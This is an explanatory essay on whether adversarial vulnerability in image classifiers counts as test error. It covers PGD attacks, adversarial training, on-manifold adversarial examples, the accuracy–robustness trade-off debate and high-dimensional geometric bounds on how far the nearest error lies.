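# Is adversarial vulnerability a form of generalisation error? On-manifold attacks and test error

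## Test error, adversarial examples and the data manifold

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers judge it by the share of new pictures it labels correctly. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. A classifier can score very well on new pictures and fail almost completely on altered ones. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) tested a large vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image in patches, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The network labelled 99.1% of the ordinary test pictures correctly. The attacks then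 altered 1,000 of the pictures it had labelled correctly, changing each colour value by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The network still labelled 1.2% of them correctly after one standard attack and none after a stronger one.

An error rate of 0.9% and near-total failure under attack could be two separate faults or one fault measured in two ways, and the remedy depends on which. If there is one fault, anything that lowers the ordinary error rate, such as more training data, should also make the classifier harder to fool. If there are two, a classifier could become perfect on ordinary pictures and stay just as easy to fool. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) argues that an adversarial example is an ordinary error if real data could still contain the altered picture,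 but not otherwise.

### What test error measures

The theory starts from a data distribution over pairs of an image x and its correct label y. The support of this distribution is the set of inputs for which every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. Engineers train the classifier on one sample from the distribution, the training set, and hold out a second, independent sample, the test set. Test error is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new random draw from the distribution. Because the distribution is unknown, engineers cannot compute this probability exactly, so they estimate it by the fraction of the test set that the classifier mislabels. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an error of 0.9% is about 90 mistakes, with a standard error of roughly 0.1 percentage points.

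Many authors call this quantity "generalisation error", but the term has two meanings. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses it for the expected error on the underlying distribution, which is test error as defined above. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) uses it for the difference between training error and test error, and *The Method of Gaps* (2024) notes that defining it by such a difference is still common. That difference is better called the generalisation gap. The two numbers can be far apart. A classifier that mislabels 10% of its training pictures and 10% of its test pictures has a test error of 10% and a gap of zero. They can also be close. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner trained a CIFAR-10 network to 98% accuracy on its training data and 80% on held-out data, which is a test error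 of 20% and a gap of 18 points. Here "generalisation error" always means test error. If it meant the gap, the claim that some adversarial examples are generalisation errors would be a different and stranger one, since a classifier with no gap can still make mistakes.

It helps to speak of the mistakes as a set. Let E, the error set, contain every input that the classifier gets wrong, and let μ(E) be the probability that a random draw lands in it:

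μ(E) = P(x ∈ E), with x drawn from the data distribution.

In the notation of Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, test error is μ(E), the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution falls in the set E of misclassified inputs. It doesn't measure where the errors lie. Suppose two digit classifiers each err on 1% of fresh digits, but one makes all its mistakes on badly scrawled sevens, while the other makes them in thin regions scattered so widely that nearly every digit is close to one. Both have the same test error, but an attacker, who does not draw inputs at random, will find the second far easier to fool. Inputs outside the support of the data distribution add nothing to μ(E), even if the classifier gets them wrong. Gilmer and colleagues describe the puzzle of adversarial examples as the fact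 that μ(E) is small but the average distance from a data point to the nearest member of E is also small.

### How an attack looks for an error

A regular adversarial attack starts from a correctly classified image x with label y and looks for a small change δ that solves

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f is the classifier and L is the loss, which training reduces. The loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The attacker wants a wrong label but works with the loss because it rises smoothly as the network loses confidence in the correct label. The label itself changes abruptly, so it doesn't show which small changes bring the image closer to being misclassified. The L∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner explain that each pixel may change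 by up to ε, with no limit on how many pixels change. The altered values must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image, but the formula doesn't otherwise require it to resemble real data.

Such small changes can greatly alter a classifier's output because their effects add up across many input values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at ε = 0.031 the shift is about 95 times m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and with equal weights they shift the sum by only about 1.7 times m. Later researchers disputed that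 linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, but the arithmetic explains why random noise can leave a network's prediction unchanged when a chosen change no larger than the noise alters it.

Goodfellow and colleagues turned the idea into an attack that takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the loss gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method today, takes many small steps instead. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the usual benchmark.

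1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, and move each value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Reset any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. Then go back to step 2.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a pixel that began at 0.9 could end anywhere between 0.6 and 1.

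Two numbers describe the outcome. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds a misclassified version within its budget. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack, so that

robust accuracy = (1 − test error) × (1 − attack success rate).

*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) reports that an MNIST network with 1.07% test error had 81.68% error under a PGD attack with ε = 0.1. The attack therefore succeeded on about 81.5% of the digits that the network had classified correctly.

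Such figures overstate the classifier's robustness if the attack is weak. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, point out that computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general and that any attack gives only an upper bound, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist. The vision transformer of the opening example still classified 56.3% of its pictures correctly under the one-step attack, but only 1.2% under PGD and none under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Robust accuracy therefore always refers to the strongest attack tried, within a stated ε.

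The main defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. At each update the procedure attacks the current batch of training images, keeps their original labels, and adjusts the network's weights w to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Over N training images this amounts to

min over w of the sum, for n = 1 to N, of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(xₙ + δ; w), yₙ).

Some variants, including the one Stutz and colleagues use, mix equal numbers of attacked and clean images. The procedure assumes that an attacked image keeps the original image's label. The data distribution supplies no label for an image it would never produce, so the procedure uses the label of the nearby clean image, as Goodfellow and colleagues remark. This assumption is harmless when ε is small, because people still see the same digit.

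Adversarial training makes networks more robust but raises their test error on clean images. When trained normally, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under a one-step attack. After adversarial training, it scored 98.8% on clean digits and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. The loss of clean accuracy is larger on photographs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the adversarially trained networks on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary network classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly. The robust network's test error of 6.4% is therefore about thirteen times that of the ordinary one. Differences in architecture account for only part of this gap, since adversarial training was associated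 with an average loss of 7.9 points among the 41 networks whose exact architecture has a published ordinary score. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial vulnerability and test error are the same fault, because the networks with more of one have less of the other. They don't settle the matter, since the training procedures differ, and a fair test would hold the procedure fixed and let test error vary.

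### The data manifold

An MNIST digit is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Almost every choice of 784 numbers gives grey static. Images of handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and one can move through that part by varying a few properties, such as the slant of the stroke, its thickness or the size of a loop. The manifold hypothesis is that real data in general lie on or near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs.

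It is easy to see when an image of a digit has left the manifold, because nobody writes in the extreme corners and the background pixels there are always black. Stutz and colleagues use EMNIST, a larger dataset in the same format as MNIST, to show that an altered image that changes one of these pixels has zero probability under the data distribution. PGD with ε = 0.3 can turn the corners of an image of a seven dark grey. A person still reads a seven, but writing and scanning a digit would not produce that image. Slanting the seven by a few degrees flips many pixels from black to white, a change far larger than ε = 0.3 allows, but the result is an ordinary seven. An image can therefore be close to the original in pixel values without being on the manifold, and vice versa.

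Rounding every pixel to black or white before classification gives a crude test of how much an attack on digits depends on unnatural pixel values. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding therefore undoes most of the changes an attack with ε = 0.3 can make. With rounding, a network without any adversarial training made at most 11.4% errors under a multi-step attack, about as good as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The method only works because the images are nearly black and white already. Photographs have no such fixed pixels, and camera noise spreads a little probability in every direction. Treating the manifold of photographs as a thin surface is therefore an idealisation, and whether an image lies on it is partly a matter of degree.

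Nobody can write down an equation for the surface of handwritten digits, so researchers use a generator, also called a decoder. It turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into an image dec(z). Changing z moves the image along the generator's surface. Sometimes the generator is known exactly. To build the FONTS data set, Stutz and colleagues randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. The typeface, letter and transformation settings completely determine each image, so the program that drew the letters is the generator.

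For handwriting they had to train a model, a VAE-GAN, which consists of three networks. An encoder maps an image to a latent code, a decoder maps the code back to an image, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish decoded images from real ones. Training penalises differences between an image and its reconstruction, keeps the codes close to a standard bell-curve distribution, and rewards the decoder when the discriminator classifies its output as real. Each image has 784 pixels, and its code has ten numbers. They trained a separate model for each class, so that shifting the code of a seven should give another seven.

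An attacker can use the encoder and decoder to search along the surface. The encoder turns an image x into a code z, the attacker looks for a small shift ζ that raises the classifier's loss, and the decoder returns the image dec(z + ζ). On digits, the changes look like changes of handwriting. In one case, the attack removed the tail of an 8. The new image is an on-manifold adversarial example if it stays on the data manifold and keeps its true label, but the classifier gets it wrong. However, a trained decoder only approximates the data manifold, so it can produce images that would never occur in the data.

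### Three statements to keep apart

Whether adversarial vulnerability is a form of generalisation error now depends on which of three statements one has in mind.

The most modest claim is that on-manifold mistakes count towards test error. If the data distribution could have produced an image and the classifier mislabels it, the image lies in the part of E that random test pictures sample. Stutz and colleagues call such examples "merely generalization errors". This claim is almost true by definition, and it doesn't establish how many such images there are or how close they are to the pictures a user is likely to submit.

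The quantitative claim that low test error makes on-manifold mistakes rare near typical inputs can fail even where the modest claim holds, depending on how the error set is spread out. Gilmer and colleagues proved a bound for artificial data on two concentric spheres and concluded that vulnerability there is "a logical consequence of the amount of test error observed". But they also found that a network with test error below one in ten million still had errors close to most data points, so in high dimensions test error may have to be extremely low before such errors become rare. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, expresses doubt that this geometry alone explains practical adversarial examples.

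Neither statement implies that all adversarial vulnerability is of this kind. A digit with grey corners doesn't count towards test error, so a classifier with zero test error could still misclassify a grey-cornered version of every digit in the test set. Goodfellow and colleagues had something similar in mind when they compared image classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that is convincing on natural data but exposed by improbable inputs. Stutz and colleagues defend the claim about on-manifold mistakes but don't accept that it extends to all attacks, because the regular attacks in their experiments left the manifold.

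## The argument that on-manifold mistakes are generalisation errors

The claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors rests on a definition and a short argument. Let x be an image with label y, let p be the data distribution and let f be the classifier. In their Definition 1, Stutz and colleagues call an altered image x̃ an on-manifold adversarial example for x if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

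p(y | x̃) is the probability that y is the correct label for an input exactly like x̃. Suppose an attacker bends the strokes of a five until the classifier labels it a six. The altered image counts as an adversarial example if such an image is still more likely to be a five than a six. If a six is now more likely, the classifier is right and the attack has failed.

The definition does not cover images that the data distribution could never produce, because p(y | x̃) is undefined there. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore apply it only where p(x̃) > 0 and leave a more general definition to future work. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) adopts a stricter rule, under which an altered input outside the classifier's domain is never adversarial, because the classifier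 is not required to label it. If the domain is the data manifold, that rule makes every adversarial example an ordinary error, but only because it stops calling off-manifold inputs, such as a seven with grey corners, adversarial, even though they fool the classifier as easily as before.

Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. An on-manifold adversarial example x̃ has non-zero probability under the data distribution.
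2. The correct label of x̃ is y, the most probable label for such an input.
3. The classifier gives x̃ a different label.
4. Test error is the probability that the classifier mislabels a fresh draw from the data distribution.
5. Therefore x̃ contributes to test error, and the attacker has merely found a mistake that a large enough test set would also have found.

Premises 2 and 3 restate Definition 1, and premise 4 is the definition of test error. The argument therefore depends on premise 1, which as stated is false for most distributions of interest.

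### From single points to regions

The program that generates the FONTS letters rotates each one by an angle chosen uniformly between −90 and 90 degrees. The probability of any exact angle, such as 12 degrees, is zero. A classifier that failed only at exactly 12 degrees would therefore have an on-manifold adversarial example but zero test error. Computers store angles with finite precision, so in practice each image has a tiny nonzero probability, but the resulting error would be too small to matter.

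Replacing the point x̃ with a region around it repairs the argument. A neural network's scores change continuously with its input, so if the wrong label has the highest score at x̃, it also has the highest score at every input close enough to x̃. If the true label probabilities change continuously too, the strict inequality in Definition 1 means that y remains the most probable label nearby. The error set E therefore contains every point of the support in some neighbourhood of x̃. Since x̃ lies in the support, this neighbourhood has positive probability, so the errors in it add to test error.

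When labels are noisy, E should contain the inputs on which the classifier departs from the most probable label, and the lowest possible test error is that of the Bayes optimal classifier, which always gives the most probable label. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial dataset of points in two squares, where the more common label in each square applies to 70% of the points. The Bayes optimal classifier has a test error of 30% on this dataset. A classifier that gives the rarer label only on a region of probability 1% errs there 70% of the time instead of 30%, which raises its test error to 30.4%.

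The repaired argument implies that if test error is zero, or as low as noisy labels allow, E contains no open region of the support. An attack confined to the support can then find only isolated points and ties. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) likewise notes that a classifier which agrees with the truth everywhere has zero adversarial risk, since no change to an input can make it err.

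No real classifier reaches that limit, and for one that falls short of it, the argument gives no upper bound on how many correctly classified inputs are close enough to a mistake for an attacker to reach it.

### Test error and on-manifold adversarial risk

The on-manifold adversarial risk of a classifier is the probability that a random data point lies within latent distance η of an error on the manifold:

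R(η) = P(dec(z + ζ) ∈ E for some shift ζ with ‖ζ‖ ≤ η), where z is the latent code of a random data point.

At η = 0 this is μ(E), the test error, and it cannot decrease as η grows. Diochnos and colleagues define the same quantity but measure distance between inputs instead of codes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk*, also measure distance between inputs but allow only altered inputs that stay on the manifold, and they note that a latent budget η can be used instead. Attacks rank differently under the two budgets when the decoder stretches some directions more than others. For example, a small step in slant may change many more pixels than an equal step in stroke thickness.

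Test error and this risk are only loosely connected, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose every image is a seven and the sevens differ only in slant, given by a latent code z drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The attacker may move z by at most η = 0.04, and the classifier errs on a few short intervals of z.

An interval of width w adds w to the test error. It also exposes every point within 0.04 on either side, so it adds w + 0.08 to the risk, provided that the intervals are far enough apart and away from the ends of the line. With n such intervals,

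test error = nw, and risk = nw + 0.08n.

| Errors on the line | Test error | On-manifold adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten evenly spaced intervals of width 0.0001 | 0.1% | 80.1% |
| One interval of width 0.001 | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| Ten evenly spaced intervals of width 0.00005 | 0.05% | 80.05% |
| Five intervals of width 0.0001 | 0.05% | 40.05% |

The classifiers in the top two rows would each make about ten mistakes on a test set of 10,000 images, yet an attacker could fool one on ten times as many inputs as the other. The risk depends almost entirely on the number of intervals and hardly at all on their width. Suppose further training halves the test error of the first classifier. If training halves the width of every interval, the risk falls only from 80.1% to 80.05%. If it instead removes five intervals and leaves the others unchanged, the risk halves along with the test error. Narrowing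 the ten intervals further could bring the test error arbitrarily close to zero, but the risk would stay above 80% until the intervals vanished, when it would drop to zero.

Test error can be arbitrarily small while the adversarial risk is 100%. For a proof about errors just off the manifold, Zhang and colleagues divide the line with n thin intervals, each of length 1/n². If a classifier erred only on those intervals, its test error would be 1/n. With n = 100, the test error is 1% and the gaps between errors are shorter than 0.01, so an attacker with η = 0.04 can reach an error from every point. With n = 1,000, the test error is 0.1% and the risk is still 100%. So no formula based only on test error can guarantee a low risk unless that error is exactly zero.

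A trained network is unlikely to scatter its errors so neatly, but simple classifiers can behave in much the same way when there are many features. Suggala and colleagues prove this for two classes of data, each with a bell-curve distribution around its own centre. Only a few features distinguish the classes. Their classifier gives those features the correct weights and each of the many irrelevant features a tiny weight. Its test error is within two percentage points of the best possible, yet small changes to the irrelevant features alone fool it on at least 95% of inputs. The altered inputs stay inside the support because the data distribution covers the whole space, and their most probable label stays the same because the relevant features don't change.

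Suppose their construction has 10,000 irrelevant features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and relevant features that allow a lowest possible test error of 0.13%. The classifier with the stray weights has a test error of 0.22%. Moving each irrelevant feature by 0.18 in the worst direction makes the classifier wrong on more than 99% of inputs. Each movement is small, but the effects of all 10,000 add up, as in the linear arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues.

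In other models the two quantities do fall together. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a true rule that divides the input space with a flat boundary, and a classifier that has learned a slightly tilted version of it. The errors fill the wedge between the two boundaries. The attacker may only move an input parallel to the true boundary, which is a little stricter than keeping the label, since the input's distance from that boundary must also stay the same. If the inputs have d features, a symmetric bell-curve distribution and a typical length of 1, and θ is the angle between the boundaries, then

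test error = θ/π, and share of inputs open to attack = 2Φ(ε√d · sin θ) − 1,

where ε is the greatest distance the attacker may move an input and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.1, a test error of 1% leaves 24.7% of inputs open to attack. At a test error of 0.5% the share is 12.5%. Halving one nearly halves the other, because extra data turns the learned boundary towards the true one and so narrows the whole wedge. Vilucchio and colleagues find that the error under these label-preserving attacks falls steadily as the training set grows, and faster than the error under unrestricted attacks. But even the best possible estimator leaves some tilt for any finite amount of data per feature, so some inputs always remain open to attack.

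Whether on-manifold attack success falls with test error thus depends on how learning removes errors. Stutz and colleagues measured a correlation between the two as they enlarged their training sets, but this is an empirical finding about their networks and datasets, and Definition 1 does not guarantee it. The shape of the data also matters. On surfaces such as the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, there is a limit to how far an error set of a given size can be from typical points.

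### When the attack changes the true label

The other requirement in Definition 1, that y remain the most probable label, is just as important. Stutz and colleagues illustrate it with a dataset of two equally common classes, one consisting of the single point x = 0 and the other of the single point x = ε. A classifier with its boundary halfway between them has zero test error. An attacker with budget ε can move 0 to ε and change the classifier's answer, but the new answer is correct because every natural input at ε belongs to the second class.

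If the original label still counted as correct, this classifier would have a robust accuracy of 0%, while one that always gave the same answer would have 50%, so accuracy and robustness would seem to conflict. Even the modest claim that on-manifold mistakes count towards test error would be false, because on-manifold attacks would always succeed against a classifier that makes no test errors. The claim therefore requires that attacks preserve the true label.

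The same issue is central to a dispute over a well-known theorem. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) construct a dataset and prove that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ay and standard deviation 1, where a is small. One such feature barely helps to predict the label, but the average of many predicts it almost perfectly.

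The attacker may change every feature by up to 2a. Subtracting 2ay from each weak feature moves its mean from ay to −ay, its mean for the opposite label. A classifier that relies on these features now gets equally strong evidence for the wrong answer. By the theorem, a classifier with a test error of at most δ has a robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p) against this attacker. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time in both cases.

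Stutz and colleagues object that the attack changes the true label, so the altered inputs are not adversarial examples under Definition 1. They work with a single weak feature, p = 0.9 and a = 3. Take an input with y = +1, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 3. The attack moves x₂ to −3. Writing N(x; m, 1) for the height of the bell curve with mean m at the point x, the odds that the label is now −1 rather than +1 are

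(0.9 × N(−3; −3, 1)) / (0.1 × N(−3; 3, 1)) = 9 × e¹⁸ ≈ 590 million to one.

This example favours the objection, because x₁ pointed to the wrong label from the start, which happens in only a tenth of cases. Usually x₁ = +1, which favours the original label by nine to one. The odds are then e¹⁸/9, which is still about 7 million to one in favour of −1.

The objection still holds when each feature moves very little. The single-feature example needs a shift of six standard deviations, which is a large perturbation, whereas the theorem is about many features with small shifts. Together, d weak features contribute 2a times their sum to the log-odds of +1 over −1. For inputs with y = +1, this contribution averages 2da² before the attack and −2da² after it. These averages are 18 and −18 both for one feature with a = 3 and for 10,000 features with a = 0.03, even though in the second case the attacker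 moves each feature by only 0.06, a small fraction of its natural variation. The random scatter around the averages is also the same in both cases. After the attack, the original label remains the more probable one for only about 0.4% of inputs.

Whether the Bayes optimal classifier on this dataset is robust therefore depends on the definition used. With p = 0.9 and these values of a, it is right 99.92% of the time on ordinary inputs, but the theorem limits its robust accuracy to 0.7%. Under Definition 1, however, it has no adversarial examples, because it always gives the most probable label. Suggala and colleagues show more generally that if perturbations must preserve the Bayes optimal label, minimising any weighted sum of test error and adversarial risk over all possible classifiers yields a Bayes optimal classifier, so there is no trade-off between the two.

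### The case for keeping the original label

None of this refutes Tsipras and colleagues' theorem, whose proof openly relies on making one class look like the other. The disagreement is over how a classifier should treat an altered input, and for some purposes their answer is better.

For example, y might record whether a patient has a disease, and the features might be 10,000 laboratory readings. If someone falsifies each reading slightly so that together they resemble those of a healthy patient, the patient is still ill, and a doctor wants the classifier to detect the illness. The probability p(y | x̃) describes patients who naturally have such readings, which isn't what the doctor needs to know. Under what Diochnos and colleagues call the corrupted-instance definition, the classifier should recover the label of the original input from a corrupted copy. This definition suits datasets in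 which the label produces the features, but it suits handwritten digits less well, since a five redrawn until it looks like a six has become a six.

The definition also depends on who judges the true label. Suggala and colleagues measure robustness against a reference classifier, which for images is human vision. Their no-trade-off result assumes that this reference is Bayes optimal, and they acknowledge that the trade-off returns if it is not. Suppose people could see x₁ but not the weak features. They would see no change after the attack and expect the classifier's answer to stay the same. A classifier could do that only by ignoring the weak features, which would reduce its accuracy from 99.92% to 90%. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that something similar happens with real images, where networks rely on brittle patterns that people disregard.

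Results on real photographs give that suggestion some support. When Tsipras and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks of at most 2/255 per colour value, its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.20% to 89.64%. Changes this small would not make people see a ship as a truck, so changes in the label people would give can't explain the loss. Suggala and colleagues prove that the original-label definition creates no trade-off either, as long as no input lies within the attack budget of one with a different Bayes optimal label. They cite a user study suggesting that CIFAR-10 fails this condition for changes larger than 0.1 per colour value, but leave open whether it holds at the smaller budgets in common use. If it holds, the loss of accuracy must come from limited data, limited networks or imperfect training.

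Keeping the original label is also practical, since researchers usually have no labels for perturbed inputs, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a compromise that requires a classifier to keep its prediction constant around each input only as far as the Bayes optimal classifier does. But the Bayes optimal classifier is also unknown, so researchers can't check this requirement directly on a sample. When perturbations are too small to change the true label, the main competing definitions coincide, as *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) notes.

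When an attack can change the true label, the original-label definition may also miss real failures. Suppose an input is a long string of random bits whose true label is "yes" when two particular bits are both 1, while the classifier answers "yes" only when those two and eighteen others are all 1. An attacker must typically flip about ten bits to change the classifier's answer, but only one on average to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong, because the true label becomes "yes" while the classifier still answers "no". Diochnos and colleagues prove that the definitions differ in this way for rules of this kind. The misclassified input lies in E and counts towards test error, but Definition 1 also excludes it because the original label is no longer the true one.

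Stutz and colleagues concede that their objection depends on their definition and that the loss used by Tsipras and colleagues may lead to a different conclusion. Their definition is the right one for the narrower claim about test error, because test error is also measured against the labels that the data distribution assigns.

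## How close the nearest error is, given the error rate

How easily an attacker can reach an error on the manifold depends on both the size of the error set and the shape of the space. In the example of sevens that differ only in slant, gathering all the errors into one interval left more than 90% of inputs out of the attacker's reach. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, an error set of 1% may lie close to almost every input however it is arranged. The same geometry applies to random noise around a single image, where it predicts fairly well how far away the nearest adversarial example is.

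### Concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues chose a dataset whose manifold they could write down exactly. Each input is a point in n-dimensional space, with n = 500. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin and half on a sphere of radius 1.3. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, and each point's label is the sphere it came from. To draw a point, a program generates a vector of 500 independent normal values and rescales it so that its length equals the sphere's radius.

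They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million such points. It classified 10 million fresh points from each sphere without a mistake, so its test error is probably around one in ten million or less.

Their attack is a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after each gradient step, because the step moves it slightly off its sphere. The altered point stays in the support and keeps its true label, which depends only on length. Every error the attack finds is therefore an on-manifold adversarial example under Definition 1, with no need for a learned generator or a human judge. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18, much less than the 1.25 between the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere.

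The attack can also continue past the first error to look for the worst one. In a plane through the origin and two of these worst-case points, the network misclassified the whole circle where the plane cuts the outer sphere. No random sample landed in this region because it takes up so little of a 500-dimensional sphere.

### The best possible arrangement of errors

These distances are small for a reason that has little to do with neural networks. Let d(E) be the mean distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error, and let μ(E) be the share of that sphere that the classifier gets wrong. Theorem 5.1 of Gilmer and colleagues limits d(E) for every possible classifier. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, but the version that they plotted and checked by simulation is approximately

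d(E) ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E)) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q.

The proof begins by finding the shape that keeps errors as far as possible, on average, from random points. In the plane, an isoperimetric inequality shows that a disc has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area, so widening it by a small margin adds the least area. On a sphere, the corresponding shape is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. No error set of the same size has a greater mean distance from random points.

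The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or about 0.045, and its distribution is very close to normal. A cap covering 1% of the sphere therefore starts 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, at a height of 0.10. Most points have a height near zero, so they need to move only about 0.10 to enter the cap. In three dimensions, a 1% cap starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from it.

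| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible mean distance to an error (n = 500) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 2 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 |

Doubling the distance to the nearest error from its value at 1% error requires an error rate several thousand times lower. If a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, at least about 98% of the sphere lies within 0.2 of an error, even if all the errors form a single cap.

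For the network with no observed errors, the nearest error was somewhat closer on average than the error rate required. The mean distance was 0.18. A cap at that mean distance would contain about 3 in 100,000 of the points on the inner sphere, which would have produced nearly 300 errors in the test. The test found none, so the network's actual error rate is much lower than the cap's.

Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 models to see how other networks compare with the bound. They used three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and five training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, with four random starts for each combination. At several stages of training, they estimated the error rate using a million random points and the mean distance to the nearest error using 100 attacks. All the models were close to the bound. A few appeared slightly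 better than the bound allows, because the attack can miss the nearest error and so overestimate the distance. The comparison covers only error rates that a million samples can detect, so the more accurate models dropped out of it as training went on.

Within that range, the quantitative claim holds on this dataset. Test error nearly determines the distance to the nearest error, and the only way to increase that distance is to reduce test error. The bound also implies that adversarial examples are not a special class of inputs here. Most errors are close to a correctly classified point, so an error found by an attacker can't be told apart from one drawn at random.

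### How a network can be wrong in most directions and almost never err

A simpler network shows how such rare but nearby errors arise. It has one hidden layer that squares its inputs, and after a rotation of the coordinates its decision depends only on the sum

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where the z's are the rotated coordinates and the α's are learned. If the sum exceeds 1, the network assigns the point to the outer sphere. It is right on every point exactly when each α lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1.

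With unlimited training data, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range and the network had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, the network still made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere, but most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

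Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.2 and the other half are 0.4, so all of them are wrong. A random point on the inner sphere has about half of its squared length in each group of coordinates, so its sum is close to 0.8 and the network classifies it correctly. The sum exceeds 1 only if more than 75% of the squared length falls in the first group, which happens less than once in a trillion random draws. An attacker can raise that share from 50% to 75% by moving the point only 0.26, because small changes to many coordinates add up, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues.

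Ordinary training does little to remove such errors. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network from coefficients that were all correct, further training lowered the average loss but moved many coefficients out of the correct range, and adversarial examples reappeared after 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the loss, and the errors are too rare to affect it.

The problem also depends on the number of dimensions. When the first experiment, with the two-layer network, was repeated in 10 to 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions and some at 100, at a mean distance of about 0.7. The failed attacks don't prove that there are no errors below 100 dimensions, but any errors there must be much harder to find.

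Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* that a classifier can separate the two spheres without error by checking whether a point's length exceeds 1.15, and that it stays correct if an attacker moves the point by any distance less than 0.15. The bound applies only to classifiers with some test error, so vulnerability can disappear abruptly when test error reaches zero, as in the interval example.

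### Error sets in real images

Images of digits vary more in some directions than in others, unlike points on a sphere. In MNIST, about 100 directions account for most of the variation among the 784 pixel values. An error set can therefore be far from most digits, and Gilmer and colleagues built one by hand. They took the direction in which the training digits vary most, set a threshold that 1% of those digits exceed, and counted every input beyond it as an error. This set contains 1% of the test digits, and the average straight-line distance from a test digit to the set is 6.59, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An ordinary network they trained had a test error of 0.7%, but the nearest error was only 1.3 away on average.

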